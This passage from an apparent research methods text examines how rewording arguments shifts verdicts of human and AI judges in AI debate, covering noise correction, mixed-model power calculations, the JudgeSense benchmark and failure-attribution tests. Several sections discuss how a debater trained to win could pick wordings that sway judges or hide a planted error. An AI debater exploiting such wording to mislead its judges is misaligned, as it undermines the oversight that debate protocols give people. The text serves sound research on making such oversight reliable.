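The correction can change which judge looks least stable. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested AI judges that apply written safety policies. Rewriting the policy flipped 7% to 9% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, so without the correction it would have looked like the least stable model. But the model also flipped 6.8% of its verdicts on identical text, and the remaining 1.1 percentage points were not statistically significant. Claude Haiku almost never flipped on identical text, so nearly all of its flips came from the rewriting.

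Subtraction fails when judges are very noisy, as a comparison of two invented judges shows:

- **A consistent judge** never contradicts itself on the same text, but rewording reverses its verdict on 10% of arguments. Its average verdict shift is ten points, and its corrected flip rate is also 10%.
- **A noisy judge** moves from a 55% to a 45% chance of siding with Alice on every argument. Its average verdict shift is also ten points, but its corrected flip rate is 0.10², or 1%.

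The noisy judge looks ten times as stable, although rewording moves both judges by the same average amount. Bellibatlu and colleagues met this problem in a pilot, when a misconfigured setting lowered a judge's agreement with itself to 86.4% and hid the entire effect of rewording. They now don't interpret a result if the judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. Self-agreement is also part of the corrected score, so this rule could bias the remaining results. They therefore report the averages with and without the rule, and their overall conclusions are the same either way.

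For a noisy AI judge, collecting many verdicts on each version, estimating the two probabilities and comparing them directly works better. The repeat arm is still useful because an absolute difference can't be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. With 100 verdicts on each version and probabilities near 50%, the estimates for two identical texts would differ by 5.6 percentage points on average. Experimenters need to know this baseline when they average absolute shifts over many arguments. Subtracting the average squared gap between identical texts from the average squared gap between wordings gives an estimate of the average δ².

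### Repeating debates with human judges

The formula 2*p*(1 − *p*) does not give the repeat flip rate for a group of people if *p* is the group's overall share. If 62 of 100 judges would always side with Alice and the other 38 never would, *p* is 0.62 but nobody ever flips. The more the judges' own probabilities differ, the further the repeat flip rate falls below the formula's value, so the experimenter has to measure the rate.

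Experts sometimes change their minds about identical evidence. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that they had compared about seven months earlier, without telling them that the pairs were repeats. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same source and 90.1% of their decisions that they did not. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive," and examiners were less consistent on pairs they had rated as difficult.

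People may remember an earlier verdict and repeat it, which makes them look less noisy than they are. Memory can also create a false wording effect, because an identical text is easier to recognize than a reworded one. Suppose judges would flip 20% of the time on either text if they remembered nothing. If half of them recognize the identical text and repeat their verdict, its flip rate falls to 10%. If only a quarter recognize the reworded text and do the same, its flip rate falls to 15%. Subtracting one rate from the other then gives a wording effect of five points when the true effect is zero.

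Putting time or other debates between the two readings makes recognition less likely, although distance made little difference in the survey experiments discussed earlier. A longer gap also gives judges time to change in other ways. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each one's function. Repeating the task months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares people's labels for the same texts before and after other annotation work, since practice may change how they judge. Repeated judging also takes time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that tired annotators may become careless or lower their standards.

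The experimenter can control for gradual changes in the judges by treating both arms alike. After the first round, a random half of the judges reread the identical debate and the other half read the reworded one, with the same interval and filler debates in between. Any effect of practice or fatigue should then appear in both arms and cancel when they are compared. Some fillers should contain edits that change the meaning, so that judges can't assume a familiar debate deserves the same verdict. Others can have an obvious winner, to identify judges who aren't paying attention.

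*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used several of these measures. Its annotators rated some pairs of texts again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed, and no rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Reversing the order makes a pair harder to recognize, but it also adds any effect of order to the measured noise. A debate experiment that reverses the order in the repeat arm should also reverse it in the reworded arm.

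### Treating arguments as a sample

Suppose 10,000 judges read the caffeine debate and Alice loses five points because of the word "abandoned". That is strong evidence about this debate, but not about formal wording in general. In a debate about bridge safety, formal language might make an engineer sound more credible.

Clark (1973), in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, criticized language studies that tested whether a result would hold for new participants but not whether it would hold for new words. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, used simulations to show that tests allowing for variation across participants or across items, but not both, produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. They also found that the stricter tests Clark proposed can miss real effects when items vary little.

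In *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) objected that careful counterbalancing greatly reduces the problem. If every item appears in every condition, no condition can benefit from easier items, and an ordinary test across participants is enough.

This objection is only partly right for rewording experiments. A Latin square controls for differences in how strong the arguments are, but not for differences in how they respond to rewording. If Alice loses 15 points with formal wording in two debates and gains five in two others, her average loss is five points. Another four debates could easily give a different average. The objection succeeds only if rewording has about the same effect on every argument, and the experimenter has to test several arguments to check that.

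In communication research, Jackson and Jacobs (1983), in *Generalizing About Messages*, recommended using several messages for each treatment. According to Brashers and Jackson (1999), in *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"*, Jackson and Jacobs also asked researchers to treat differences between messages as a source of random variation. Morley, a critic, preferred separate studies of single messages, which a meta-analysis could later combine. Jackson, O'Keefe and Jacobs (1988), in *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages*, replied that testing many messages in one study is more dependable, efficient and practical. For debate, one large experiment also keeps the judges, instructions and editing rules the same across arguments.

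Statisticians call a factor random if its levels are a sample from a larger set, and fixed if they are the only levels of interest. Researchers rarely draw messages at random, and according to *The Messages Replication Factor* (1994), it was still controversial whether to treat them as random or fixed. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue that there are far too many possible sentences to list, so the materials in a study must be a sample. But a sample can be unrepresentative. A debate experimenter can reduce this risk by defining a pool, such as all the debates from one training run, and drawing from it at random before anyone sees a verdict. The detective-story study instead chose its debates by their effect on AI models' verdicts.

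Collecting more debates on one topic does not show whether the results apply to other topics. Siahkamari and colleagues ran 480 conversations of 40 messages each and correctly counted 480 observations instead of 19,200, but all the conversations were about the causes of climate change. Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015), in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, recommend that anyone repeating an experiment use new materials as well as new participants, and often more of them.

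### Why more judges can't replace more arguments

A **mixed model** estimates the average effect of rewording along with how much the effect varies. For a verdict by judge *j* on argument *i* in paraphrase *k*, one version is

*y* = β₀ + *s*<sub>*i*</sub> + *u*<sub>*j*</sub> + (β₁ + *t*<sub>*i*</sub> + *w*<sub>*ik*</sub> + *v*<sub>*j*</sub>)*c* + *e*

*y* is 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does, and *c* is 0 for the original wording and 1 for a reworded version. The strength of the argument is *s*, and the judge's general leniency toward Alice is *u*. The average shift is β₁, which can be positive or negative. The next three terms are how far the shift differs from this average for a particular argument (*t*), paraphrase (*w*) or judge (*v*), and *e* is the remaining noise. Analysts usually fit such a model to the log-odds of a win, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1, but the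 simpler form is easier to read.

Suppose *n* arguments have *m* paraphrases each, and *J* judges give *N* verdicts in a counterbalanced design, half on originals and half on reworded versions. Adding a paraphrase term to Judd and colleagues' formula gives the standard error of the average shift:

SE² = σ<sub>*t*</sub>²/*n* + σ<sub>*w*</sub>²/(*nm*) + σ<sub>*v*</sub>²/*J* + 4σ<sub>*e*</sub>²/*N*

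Counterbalancing has removed *s* and *u*. Adding judges shrinks the last two terms, but the first two depend only on the numbers of arguments and paraphrases.

Suppose the effect of rewording has a standard deviation of ten points across arguments, five across paraphrases of one argument and five across judges, and that the noise in a single verdict is 50 points. The table gives results for one paraphrase per argument.

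| Arguments | Judges | Debates per judge | Verdicts | Standard error (points) | Average shift detectable with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 800 | 4 | 3,200 | 5.9 | 16.4 |
| 4 | 8,000 | 4 | 32,000 | 5.6 | 15.7 |
| 16 | 200 | 16 | 3,200 | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| 64 | 200 | 16 | 3,200 | 2.3 | 6.4 |

Using ten times as many judges barely improves an experiment with four arguments. Even with unlimited judges, the experiment would have only about a one in seven chance of detecting an average shift of five points. Writing five paraphrases of each argument would lower the standard error only to 5.1. Detecting that shift reliably takes about 40 arguments, however many judges take part. The figures for four arguments are optimistic, because four debates give a poor estimate of how much debates vary.

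An analyst who treated the 32,000 verdicts in the second row as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.56 points, a tenth of the true value. If rewording had no average effect across arguments, this analysis would still find a significant effect in about 85% of such experiments.

*Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) develops methods for planning studies that sample both people and materials. Many studies have too few materials. Judd and colleagues cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items.

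An experiment can include more debates without each judge having to read more. If 30 people judge 15 items each, the study covers 15 items when everyone shares the same set, 45 when three groups of ten have separate sets, and 450 when each person has their own. The last row of the table relies on this, since each judge reads only 16 of the 64 debates.

Ayyagari's results show the same pattern in AI judges. When Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked ten models, rerunning the judge never changed which models beat the reference model. But between four and six of the nine neighboring pairs in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because each benchmark contained a limited sample of prompts.

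AI judges are a sample too, and models from one company may share the same weaknesses. Seven of the 25 judges that Bellibatlu and colleagues studied came from a single company. When they allowed for this, their standard errors were 1.37 to 1.63 times larger, and the effect of rewording exceeded their threshold for practical importance on two tasks instead of four.

The model also estimates how much the shifts vary, and a debate protocol may depend more on this variation than on the average shift. If the shifts are normally distributed, with an average of five points and the standard deviations above, about one reworded argument in ten would move verdicts by more than 20 points.

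## What experiments on human and model judges have found

The last calculation used invented figures for how much shifts in verdicts vary. Real figures would require experiments in which judges read the same arguments in different wordings. Published experiments with human judges of AI debates have compared ways of running a debate, such as using one AI adviser or two. Some tests of AI judges are closer to what is needed because they change only the wording.

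### Human judges of AI debates

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had human judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. In debate, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, which had the full text, argued for different answers and supported them with quotes that software checked against the story. In consultancy, the comparison condition, a single model argued for one answer, right or wrong. Each format had an interactive version, in which the judge questioned the models, and a static version, in which the judge read a finished transcript. Judges were equally accurate in the two versions of debate. No condition presented the same argument in different wording.

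Each model wrote 16 candidates for its argument, and another model chose the most persuasive, much as Alice learns to prefer "quit" to "abandoned." In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the correct side benefited more, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. But the candidates could differ in their quotes and reasons as well as their phrasing, so these tests don't isolate the effect of phrasing. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common cause was the substance of the argument for the correct answer, which was weak and usually relied on badly chosen quotes.

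Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge factual claims, for example about how well cloth masks work, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Among judges with mainstream views, most of debate's advantage came from misleading fewer people who had started with the right answer. Debate turned a right answer into a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions, compared with 22.9% for consultancy. Judges questioned the AI systems in every round, so the text changed from one session to the next. Unless several judges read the same text, researchers can't estimate how likely it is to produce a given verdict, or how much that probability shifts between two versions.

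Carro and colleagues wrote their debates in advance. They started from 100 pairs of opposing statements and presented each pair of arguments in both orders, for 200 debates. Swapping the order controls for a preference for the first or second position, but it doesn't measure the effect of phrasing because the wording stays the same. Across five experiments, the researchers varied whether people saw a debate or a consultancy, which question they answered afterward, and whether they judged alone or in groups.

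In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied simpler kinds of help than a full debate. Participants answered hard questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, using an AI system they knew was usually right. In one experiment, half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before chatting with the system. In the other, everyone saw the system's answer and checked it online, and half also received a list of AI-written questions to research. Neither kind of help improved overall accuracy. After the online research, people were more confident in the system's answer even when it was wrong.

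A judge who already expects one side to be right may pay little attention to how either side phrases its case, so a rewording experiment should hide which answer the AI system would give if asked directly. The longer preprint, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' *Confirmation bias* (2025), also reports that questions in the online research experiment varied about three times as much as participants did, with standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on the log-odds scale. This variation is in how hard the questions were, not in how much rewording changes the verdicts on them, but it is another reason not to rely on a handful of questions.

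| Study | People | What varied | Correct afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 21 | Debate or consultancy; questioning the models or only reading | 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | Debate or consultancy; judges' earlier beliefs | 70.1% with debate, 60.0% with consultancy |
| Recchia and colleagues, arguments | 192 | Arguments for both answers, or none | 73% with arguments, 69% without |
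| Recchia and colleagues, online research | 106 | Research questions, or none | 73% with questions, 74% without |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 | Debate or consultancy; question asked; judging alone or in groups | 57.6% with debate, 48.8% with consultancy |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of wording, and most are too small to measure a modest one. Khan and colleagues collected 953 test verdicts. If they had reworded one side's argument in a random half of the sessions, they would have had 80% power only for shifts of about nine percentage points or more, assuming verdicts near an even split. Rahman and colleagues ran 448 debates, for which the threshold would have been about 13 points. Allowing for differences between questions would raise both thresholds.

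The detective-story study described earlier comes closest to a rewording experiment on human debate judges, but its 8.6-point shift did not come from wording alone.

### Wording effects outside debate

Some survey experiments, including the "Asian disease" and "welfare" experiments described earlier, changed the wording while keeping the facts nearly the same, but their participants did not judge debates.

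Researchers reuse these examples because they produce clear effects, so the examples probably overstate the effect of an ordinary paraphrase. Participants also had no opponent to point out that saving 200 of 600 people means letting 400 die. In a debate, Bob could restate Alice's case in neutral terms, which might remove much of the effect. An experimenter could test this by showing judges both wordings, with and without Bob's reply.

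Persuasion experiments could show how much phrasing matters by testing many wordings of the same content on one issue. The spread of the results would estimate how much the effects of individual wordings vary. However, the persuasion research closest to AI debate compares messages that differ in content as well as wording.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies that compared messages written by people with messages written by AI models. On average, the two were almost equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in favor of the models (95% interval −0.048 to 0.093). If voters were evenly split on a yes-or-no question and normally distributed opinions determined their votes, this would be a difference of about 0.8 percentage points (interval about −2 to 4).

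Although the average difference was close to zero, models may have been clearly more persuasive than people in some settings and clearly less persuasive in others. About three-quarters of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error. But the studies covered different topics and audiences, so this variation can't be used to estimate the variation between paraphrases of one argument.

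Judges may also get used to a style. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that AI-written messages were longer and had more complex sentences than human ones. The AI messages became less persuasive as the experiment went on, while the human messages stayed about as persuasive. Participants may have learned to recognize the models' style, or they may have grown wary after encountering false claims. If style effects fade with experience, an experiment in which each person judges one debate would overestimate how much rewording shifts the verdicts of people who judge every day.

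Alice could win more debates if she knew which wording worked on each judge. Research on this kind of tailoring has had mixed results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites several studies in which personalized messages were more persuasive, and one in which targeted messages did no better than general ones. Personalizing a message usually changes its reasons as well as its wording, so the gain from wording alone could be smaller.

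### AI judges with reworded instructions

JudgeSense, a benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, measures whether AI judges give the same answer when their instructions are reworded. It has 880 items from collections that people had already labeled. For example, one instruction for judging facts is "Is this statement factually correct?" and the reworded version is "Is the following statement accurate?" The judge must answer yes or no to each, and the statement stays the same.

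Bellibatlu and colleagues gave each of 25 AI judges every item four times, twice with each of two wordings of the instruction. They calculated how often a judge agreed with itself when the prompt was identical and how often it did when the wording changed. The difference is the agreement lost to rewording. On the coherence task, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same rating 99.8% of the time on identical prompts and 79.2% of the time across the two wordings, a loss of 20.6 percentage points.

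The table gives average losses across judges. The standard errors account for some judges coming from the same company. Bellibatlu and colleagues considered a loss of more than 0.02 large enough to matter in practice, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results.

| Task | Judge's decision | Items | Loss of agreement | Standard error | Clearly above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
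| Coherence | Rate a summary from 1 to 5 | 250 | 0.181 | 0.026 | Yes |
| Factuality | Say whether a statement is correct | 250 | 0.057 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Preference | Choose the better of two responses | 130 | 0.045 | 0.012 | No |
| Relevance | Choose the passage that better answers a query | 250 | 0.034 | 0.010 | No |

Coherence ratings showed the largest loss, partly because a five-point scale gives a judge more ways to change its answer. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. Most changes on the full scale were one point. A debate judge who picks a winner also chooses between two options, so 0.074 is the fairer figure for comparison.

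For a two-way choice, the loss of agreement estimates the average of δ², the squared verdict shift, by the subtraction formula given earlier. A loss of 0.057 on factuality is therefore compatible with a range of average shifts. If a judge always gives the same verdict on identical text, rewording either flips its verdict on an item or leaves it unchanged, so the average shift equals the loss, or 5.7 percentage points. If rewording instead shifts the verdict on every item by the same amount, each shift is √0.057, or about 24 points. The true average lies between these extremes, probably nearer the lower one, because most judges repeated their factuality verdicts at least 95% of the time.

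Judges differed widely in how much agreement they lost. On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 0.062 and Llama 3 8B lost 0.332. Size did not predict stability among three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The largest lost slightly more agreement on relevance than the smallest.

### How noise can look like stability

The results for DeepSeek V4 Flash show why Bellibatlu and colleagues set aside judges that give an identical prompt the same rating less than 90% of the time. On coherence, it lost only 0.054 to rewording, less than any judge that met this standard, but it repeated its rating only 67% of the time.

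The rule excluded 11 of the 98 results, six of them on coherence. Including all 11 would lower the average loss on coherence from 0.181 to 0.158 and raise the average loss on relevance from 0.034 to 0.039. Of the remaining 87 results, 36 were smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, so a loss near zero for one judge on one task is weak evidence that the judge is stable.

The software around a model can also change the measurement. Bellibatlu and colleagues reran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, a program that manages a model's work. The harness sent the model items in batches of 50. The model's agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its measured loss from rewording shrank from 0.206 to 0.124. The added noise made the judge look less sensitive to wording.

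### Why the first JudgeSense was withdrawn

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of the benchmark after reviewers examined it. In that version, the correct answer always came first, and one instruction reversed the meaning of yes and no, which made a judge that answered both wordings correctly seem to contradict itself. The researchers had also described the 75 items as coming from existing benchmarks, but had written them directly into the program.

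In the first version, Bellibatlu and colleagues tested only three judges, all from one company, and concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. With 25 judges, the differences between judges were about as large as those between tasks, so the researchers withdrew that claim too.

New faults appeared during the rebuilding. The rotation that assigned instructions to items happened to match the pattern of correct answers, so a judge could work out the correct answer from the pair of instructions. Some responses also appeared in several comparisons with contradictory labels. Bellibatlu and colleagues found these faults by checking how well a judge with no understanding would do. On the finished benchmark, always choosing the first answer is right 50% of the time, and always choosing the longer one is right 48% to 51% of the time, depending on the task.

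A program confirmed that the two instructions in each pair require the same kind of answer, but no independent person or model checked whether they require the same judgment in all 40 pairs. Some of the measured loss could therefore come from small differences in meaning.

JudgeSense also rewords only the instruction to the judge, not the argument. In Alice's debate, the developers choose that instruction and can fix it for both debaters before the debate begins, so Alice can't gain an advantage by rewording it. She can choose between "quit" and "abandoned" in her argument, but JudgeSense doesn't test that kind of change. A judge might react strongly to its instructions and hardly at all to a debater's phrasing, or the reverse, so JudgeSense's results don't measure how much verdicts shift when arguments are reworded. Experimenters can still copy its design by giving each judge two versions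 of an argument, twice each, under one fixed instruction.

### AI judges with reworded reasoning

*Auditing Failure Attribution* describes a test closer to Alice's case, because it changes the text that the judge evaluates. The judges read 30-step records of an AI agent doing household tasks in a text-based game. One step in each record contains a planted error, and the judge has to name that step. In one record, the agent has to find a cellphone and decides that a CD will do.

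In 285 records, DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote the agent's reasoning at the faulty step. It was given only the passage it was rewriting, so it could not adjust the wording to suit the rest of the record. The average length of the passages hardly changed, from 39.5 words to 40.9. People checked a sample of 60 rewrites and rated 56 as equivalent in meaning and four as slightly different.

Accuracy rose by 1.40 percentage points for GPT-4.1 (95% interval −2.15 to 4.91) and 0.35 points for Claude Sonnet 5 (−2.70 to 3.50). Neither change was distinguishable from zero. As a control, DeepSeek also reworded the step before the error, and accuracy fell by 1.75 and 0.35 points, respectively. Those changes were not distinguishable from zero either.

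The judges did use the reasoning. When the researchers removed it from all 311 records in the full set, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 15.1%. But nobody had written the reasoning to persuade a judge, and no opponent disputed it. A debater trained to win would look for whatever wording moves the judge most, so this test may understate the effect of wording in a debate.

### Steady accuracy and changing answers

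When the faulty step was reworded, accuracy barely moved, but GPT-4.1 changed its answer on 44 of the 285 records and Claude Sonnet 5 on 46. The table shows how each judge's answers changed. "Other changes" are mostly moves from one wrong step to another.

| Judge | Reworded step | Same answer | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Faulty step | 241 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
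| GPT-4.1 | Step before it | 248 | 15 | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Faulty step | 239 | 10 | 11 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Step before it | 239 | 11 | 10 | 25 |

Changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong cancel out in the accuracy figure, just as opposite changes do in the verdict shift. For GPT-4.1, 16 of 285 answers became right and 12 became wrong, a net gain of four answers, or 1.40 percentage points.

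A debater who can choose the wording could exploit verdict changes that cancel out in overall accuracy. GPT-4.1 found the error under both wordings in 162 records and under at least one in 190. Its accuracy would be 56.8% if someone trying to hide the error chose the more misleading wording each time, and 66.7% if someone trying to expose the error chose the wording instead. The two sets of texts differ by almost ten points despite having nearly the same meaning, and a choice among more paraphrases could widen the gap.

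This calculation assumes that the same answers would change again if the test were repeated. *Auditing Failure Attribution* does not report a test in which the judges reread identical records, so some of the 44 and 46 changes may be noise. In the control, rewording the harmless step before the error changed 37 of GPT-4.1's answers and 46 of Claude Sonnet 5's, about as many as rewording the error itself. The judges may have responded to small changes anywhere in the record, or their answers may have varied even without a change in wording. Distinguishing between these explanations would require having the judges reread identical records.

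Testing with paraphrases alone can also make a judge look reliable when it depends on a cue that rewording leaves in place. The researchers trained two smaller models on the benchmark's own answers. Both found the faulty step in at least 99.7% of records, and rewording that step did not lower their accuracy. But in these records the agent's reasoning happened to stop right after the planted error, and the trained models had learned to rely on that. When the researchers filled the later steps with ordinary reasoning about the task, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by at most nine points.

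The position of an edit also mattered. Adding one bland sentence to every step after the error lowered one trained model's accuracy by 59.2 points, while adding it to every step before the error had no harmful effect.

### What AI judges can show about human judges

Experimenters can use AI judges to try out many edits quickly and to find faults in a design before paying human judges. Suppose a set of debates is meant to test whether formal wording persuades judges, but the formal versions are usually longer. A simple program that always picks the longer argument would reveal the problem. Similar checks exposed faults in JudgeSense.

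AI judges may also help identify which arguments are sensitive to wording. The detective-story study hints at this, since people's verdicts also shifted in the debates where AI models' verdicts had shifted. But the study included no altered debates in which every model's verdict had stayed the same, and people's verdicts might have shifted just as much in those.

An experimenter could test whether AI judges help identify the arguments whose rewording sways people. Suppose AI judges read 200 reworded arguments, and human judges then read the 20 that moved the AI judges most, along with 20 chosen at random from the other 180. If people shift by an average of nine points on the first group and three on the second, the AI judges have helped. The estimated average shift over all 200 arguments is then 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 3, or 3.6 points. Averaging the 40 tested arguments without weighting them would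 give six points, because the arguments that most moved the AI judges make up half of the test but only a tenth of the pool.

Results from AI judges can't be used to estimate how much human judges' verdicts shift. Carro and colleagues tested both on the same topics and found that debate raised human accuracy by about 16 points. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall was not quite statistically significant. The models were much more accurate to begin with, so they had less room to improve, but this doesn't explain why one improved and the other got worse.

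Similar accuracy would not show that AI judges respond to wording as people do, because two equally accurate groups can be wrong about different debates and respond to different phrases. In the COVID-19 study, ordinary AI judges were right 69.8% of the time after a debate, and people were right 70.1% of the time. Rahman and colleagues then gave AI judges personas designed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. Their accuracy rose to 78.5%, which was further from people's accuracy than that of the ordinary AI judges.

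Human and model judges probably differ in noise too. Many of the JudgeSense models gave consistent verdicts on factuality more than 99% of the time, while the fingerprint examiners described earlier repeated only about 90% of their decisions. An experimenter who used such a model to estimate the flip rate would probably recruit too few people for a within-subject study.

None of this is a problem when the protocol uses an AI judge, such as a reward model, because the goal is then to measure how much that judge's own verdicts shift. Claude Haiku 4.5's results changed inside an agent harness, so the measurement should use the same software and settings as the protocol.

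## Estimating how far verdicts move per unit of edit

A rewording experiment measures the verdict shift δ only for the pairs of texts that judges read. To predict the effect of other rewordings, researchers can relate δ to the edit size *s* and estimate the judge sensitivity constant, the shift per unit of edit size. Different ways of combining the same results can produce very different constants. Noise tends to make the largest estimates too high, while rewordings that nobody tested can make them too low.

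### Three possible constants

Let *s* be the number of changed words divided by the 20 words in Alice's original sentence. Changing one word gives *s* = 0.05, and changing eight gives *s* = 0.4. The "abandoned" version changes five words, so *s* = 0.25, and its five-point shift gives δ/*s* = 0.05/0.25 = 0.2.

Suppose that 100 rewordings each change two words, so that *s* = 0.1. Ninety of them shift verdicts by one percentage point, nine by five points and one by 40 points. The table gives three constants for these invented results.

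| Constant | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope of δ on *s* | 0.175 | Predicting the average shift for edits of a given size |
| 95th percentile of δ/*s* | 0.5 | Setting a limit that 95% of rewordings meet |
| Maximum of δ/*s* | 4 | Setting a limit that every rewording meets |

The maximum ratio is the Lipschitz constant *L* of the verdict probability, the smallest number for which δ ≤ *Ls* holds for every pair of texts.

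*L* can be a poor description of how judges usually behave. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that a single pair of points can make a Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large, even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. It proposes an average constant for studying how hard a function is to learn. An average also suits measuring how much ordinary paraphrasing matters. But a debater trained to win would look for the one rewording in 100 that moves verdicts by 40 points, so a guarantee against such a debater has to use the maximum.

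### Why the smallest edits give the largest ratios

Suppose 400 judges read each of two wordings, and about 62% side with Alice on both. The standard error of the difference between the two shares is

√(2 × 0.62 × 0.38 / 400) = 0.0343

or about 3.4 percentage points. Dividing the difference by the edit size divides its error by the same number. For an edit of size 0.4, the ratio has a standard error of 0.0343/0.4, or about 0.09. For an edit of size 0.05, the error is 0.0343/0.05, or about 0.69.

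In an experiment with 20 edits of size 0.4 and 20 of size 0.05, all with a true ratio of 0.2, the largest observed ratio would typically be about 0.36 among the size-0.4 edits and about 1.5, more than seven times the true value, among the size-0.05 edits. An analyst who picked the edit with the largest ratio would almost always pick a one-word edit and conclude that judges are extremely sensitive to it.

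Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, warns that estimators based on the largest slope between data points can "explode" when the data are noisy. Adding judges reduces the noise, but slowly. Measuring the verdict change per word as precisely for a one-word edit as for an eight-word edit takes 64 times as many judges, or 25,600 per wording instead of 400.

Leaving out the smallest edits would reduce the noise, but the largest true ratio usually occurs among them. Suppose a paraphrase changes five words and shifts verdicts by five points. If the experimenter changes the words one at a time, the five shifts must add up to at least five points, so at least one change shifts verdicts by a point or more. That change has a ratio at least as large as the whole paraphrase's. The same reasoning applies whenever every intermediate text is a usable argument. But detecting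 a one-point shift takes tens of thousands of judges, as the earlier sample sizes show.

A large ratio for a small edit may therefore be real. If Alice loses four points from "abandoned" alone, the ratio is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, four times the ratio for the full "abandoned" version. The experimenter can check by showing the edits with the most extreme ratios to a new group of judges. Chance errors from the original group won't carry over, so an exaggerated ratio will usually fall.

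### Reducing the effect of noise

One remedy is to use a range of edit sizes for each argument. Suppose an experimenter has 2,000 judges and shows each of five versions, with edit sizes 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, to a different 400. The slope of a line fitted to the five shares has a standard error of about 0.077. Splitting the judges between the original and the size-0.4 version would lower the standard error to 0.054, but it wouldn't show whether the shift grows steadily. If most of the shift appears by size 0.1, a straight line underestimates the effect of small edits.

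Pooling results across many arguments reduces the error further. The analyst averages the squared differences and subtracts the part due to noise, as with the repeat arm. Here that part is the squared standard error, SE². The analyst then takes the square root and divides by the edit size to get a corrected ratio. The table shows the expected results with 400 judges per wording if the true ratio is always 0.2. The observed difference is the square root of the average squared difference.

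| Edit size | True shift (points) | Observed difference (points) | Ratio before correction | Ratio after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 3.6 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 8 | 8.7 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Without the correction, a judge pool that responds in exact proportion to edit size seems to react most strongly, per word changed, to the smallest edits. The corrected figures are averages over many arguments. In a small experiment, the observed average could fall below SE² by chance, and subtracting SE² would then give a negative number, which has no real square root.

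**Shrinkage** adjusts individual ratios by pulling each one toward the average, with noisier ratios moving further. Suppose all the edits make Alice's wording more formal, and the analyst counts a loss for Alice as positive. The true ratios have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation τ of 0.2. The adjusted ratio is

0.2 + *w* × (observed ratio − 0.2), where *w* = τ² / (τ² + SE<sub>ratio</sub>²)

For a one-word edit, *w* is about 0.08, so an observed ratio of 1.5 shrinks to 0.30. For an eight-word edit, *w* is about 0.84, so an observed ratio of 0.5 shrinks only to 0.45. The eight-word edit now ranks higher because its evidence is stronger.

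The model behind shrinkage also gives a high quantile of the true ratios. If they are normally distributed, 95% of them are below 0.2 + 1.645 × 0.2, or about 0.53. But the method treats a very large ratio on a small edit as probably noise, so it would also shrink the ratio of a phrase that really sways judges. It is more useful for estimating typical and fairly high ratios than for estimating the maximum.

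Huang describes a method that divides the possible inputs into small regions, fits a linear regression to the pooled data in each and takes the steepest slope. For rewordings, each argument could serve as a region, with one line fitted to its graded versions. Pooling reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. If 40 arguments all had a true slope of 0.2 and each fitted slope had a standard error of 0.077, the steepest fitted slope would still typically be about 0.36.

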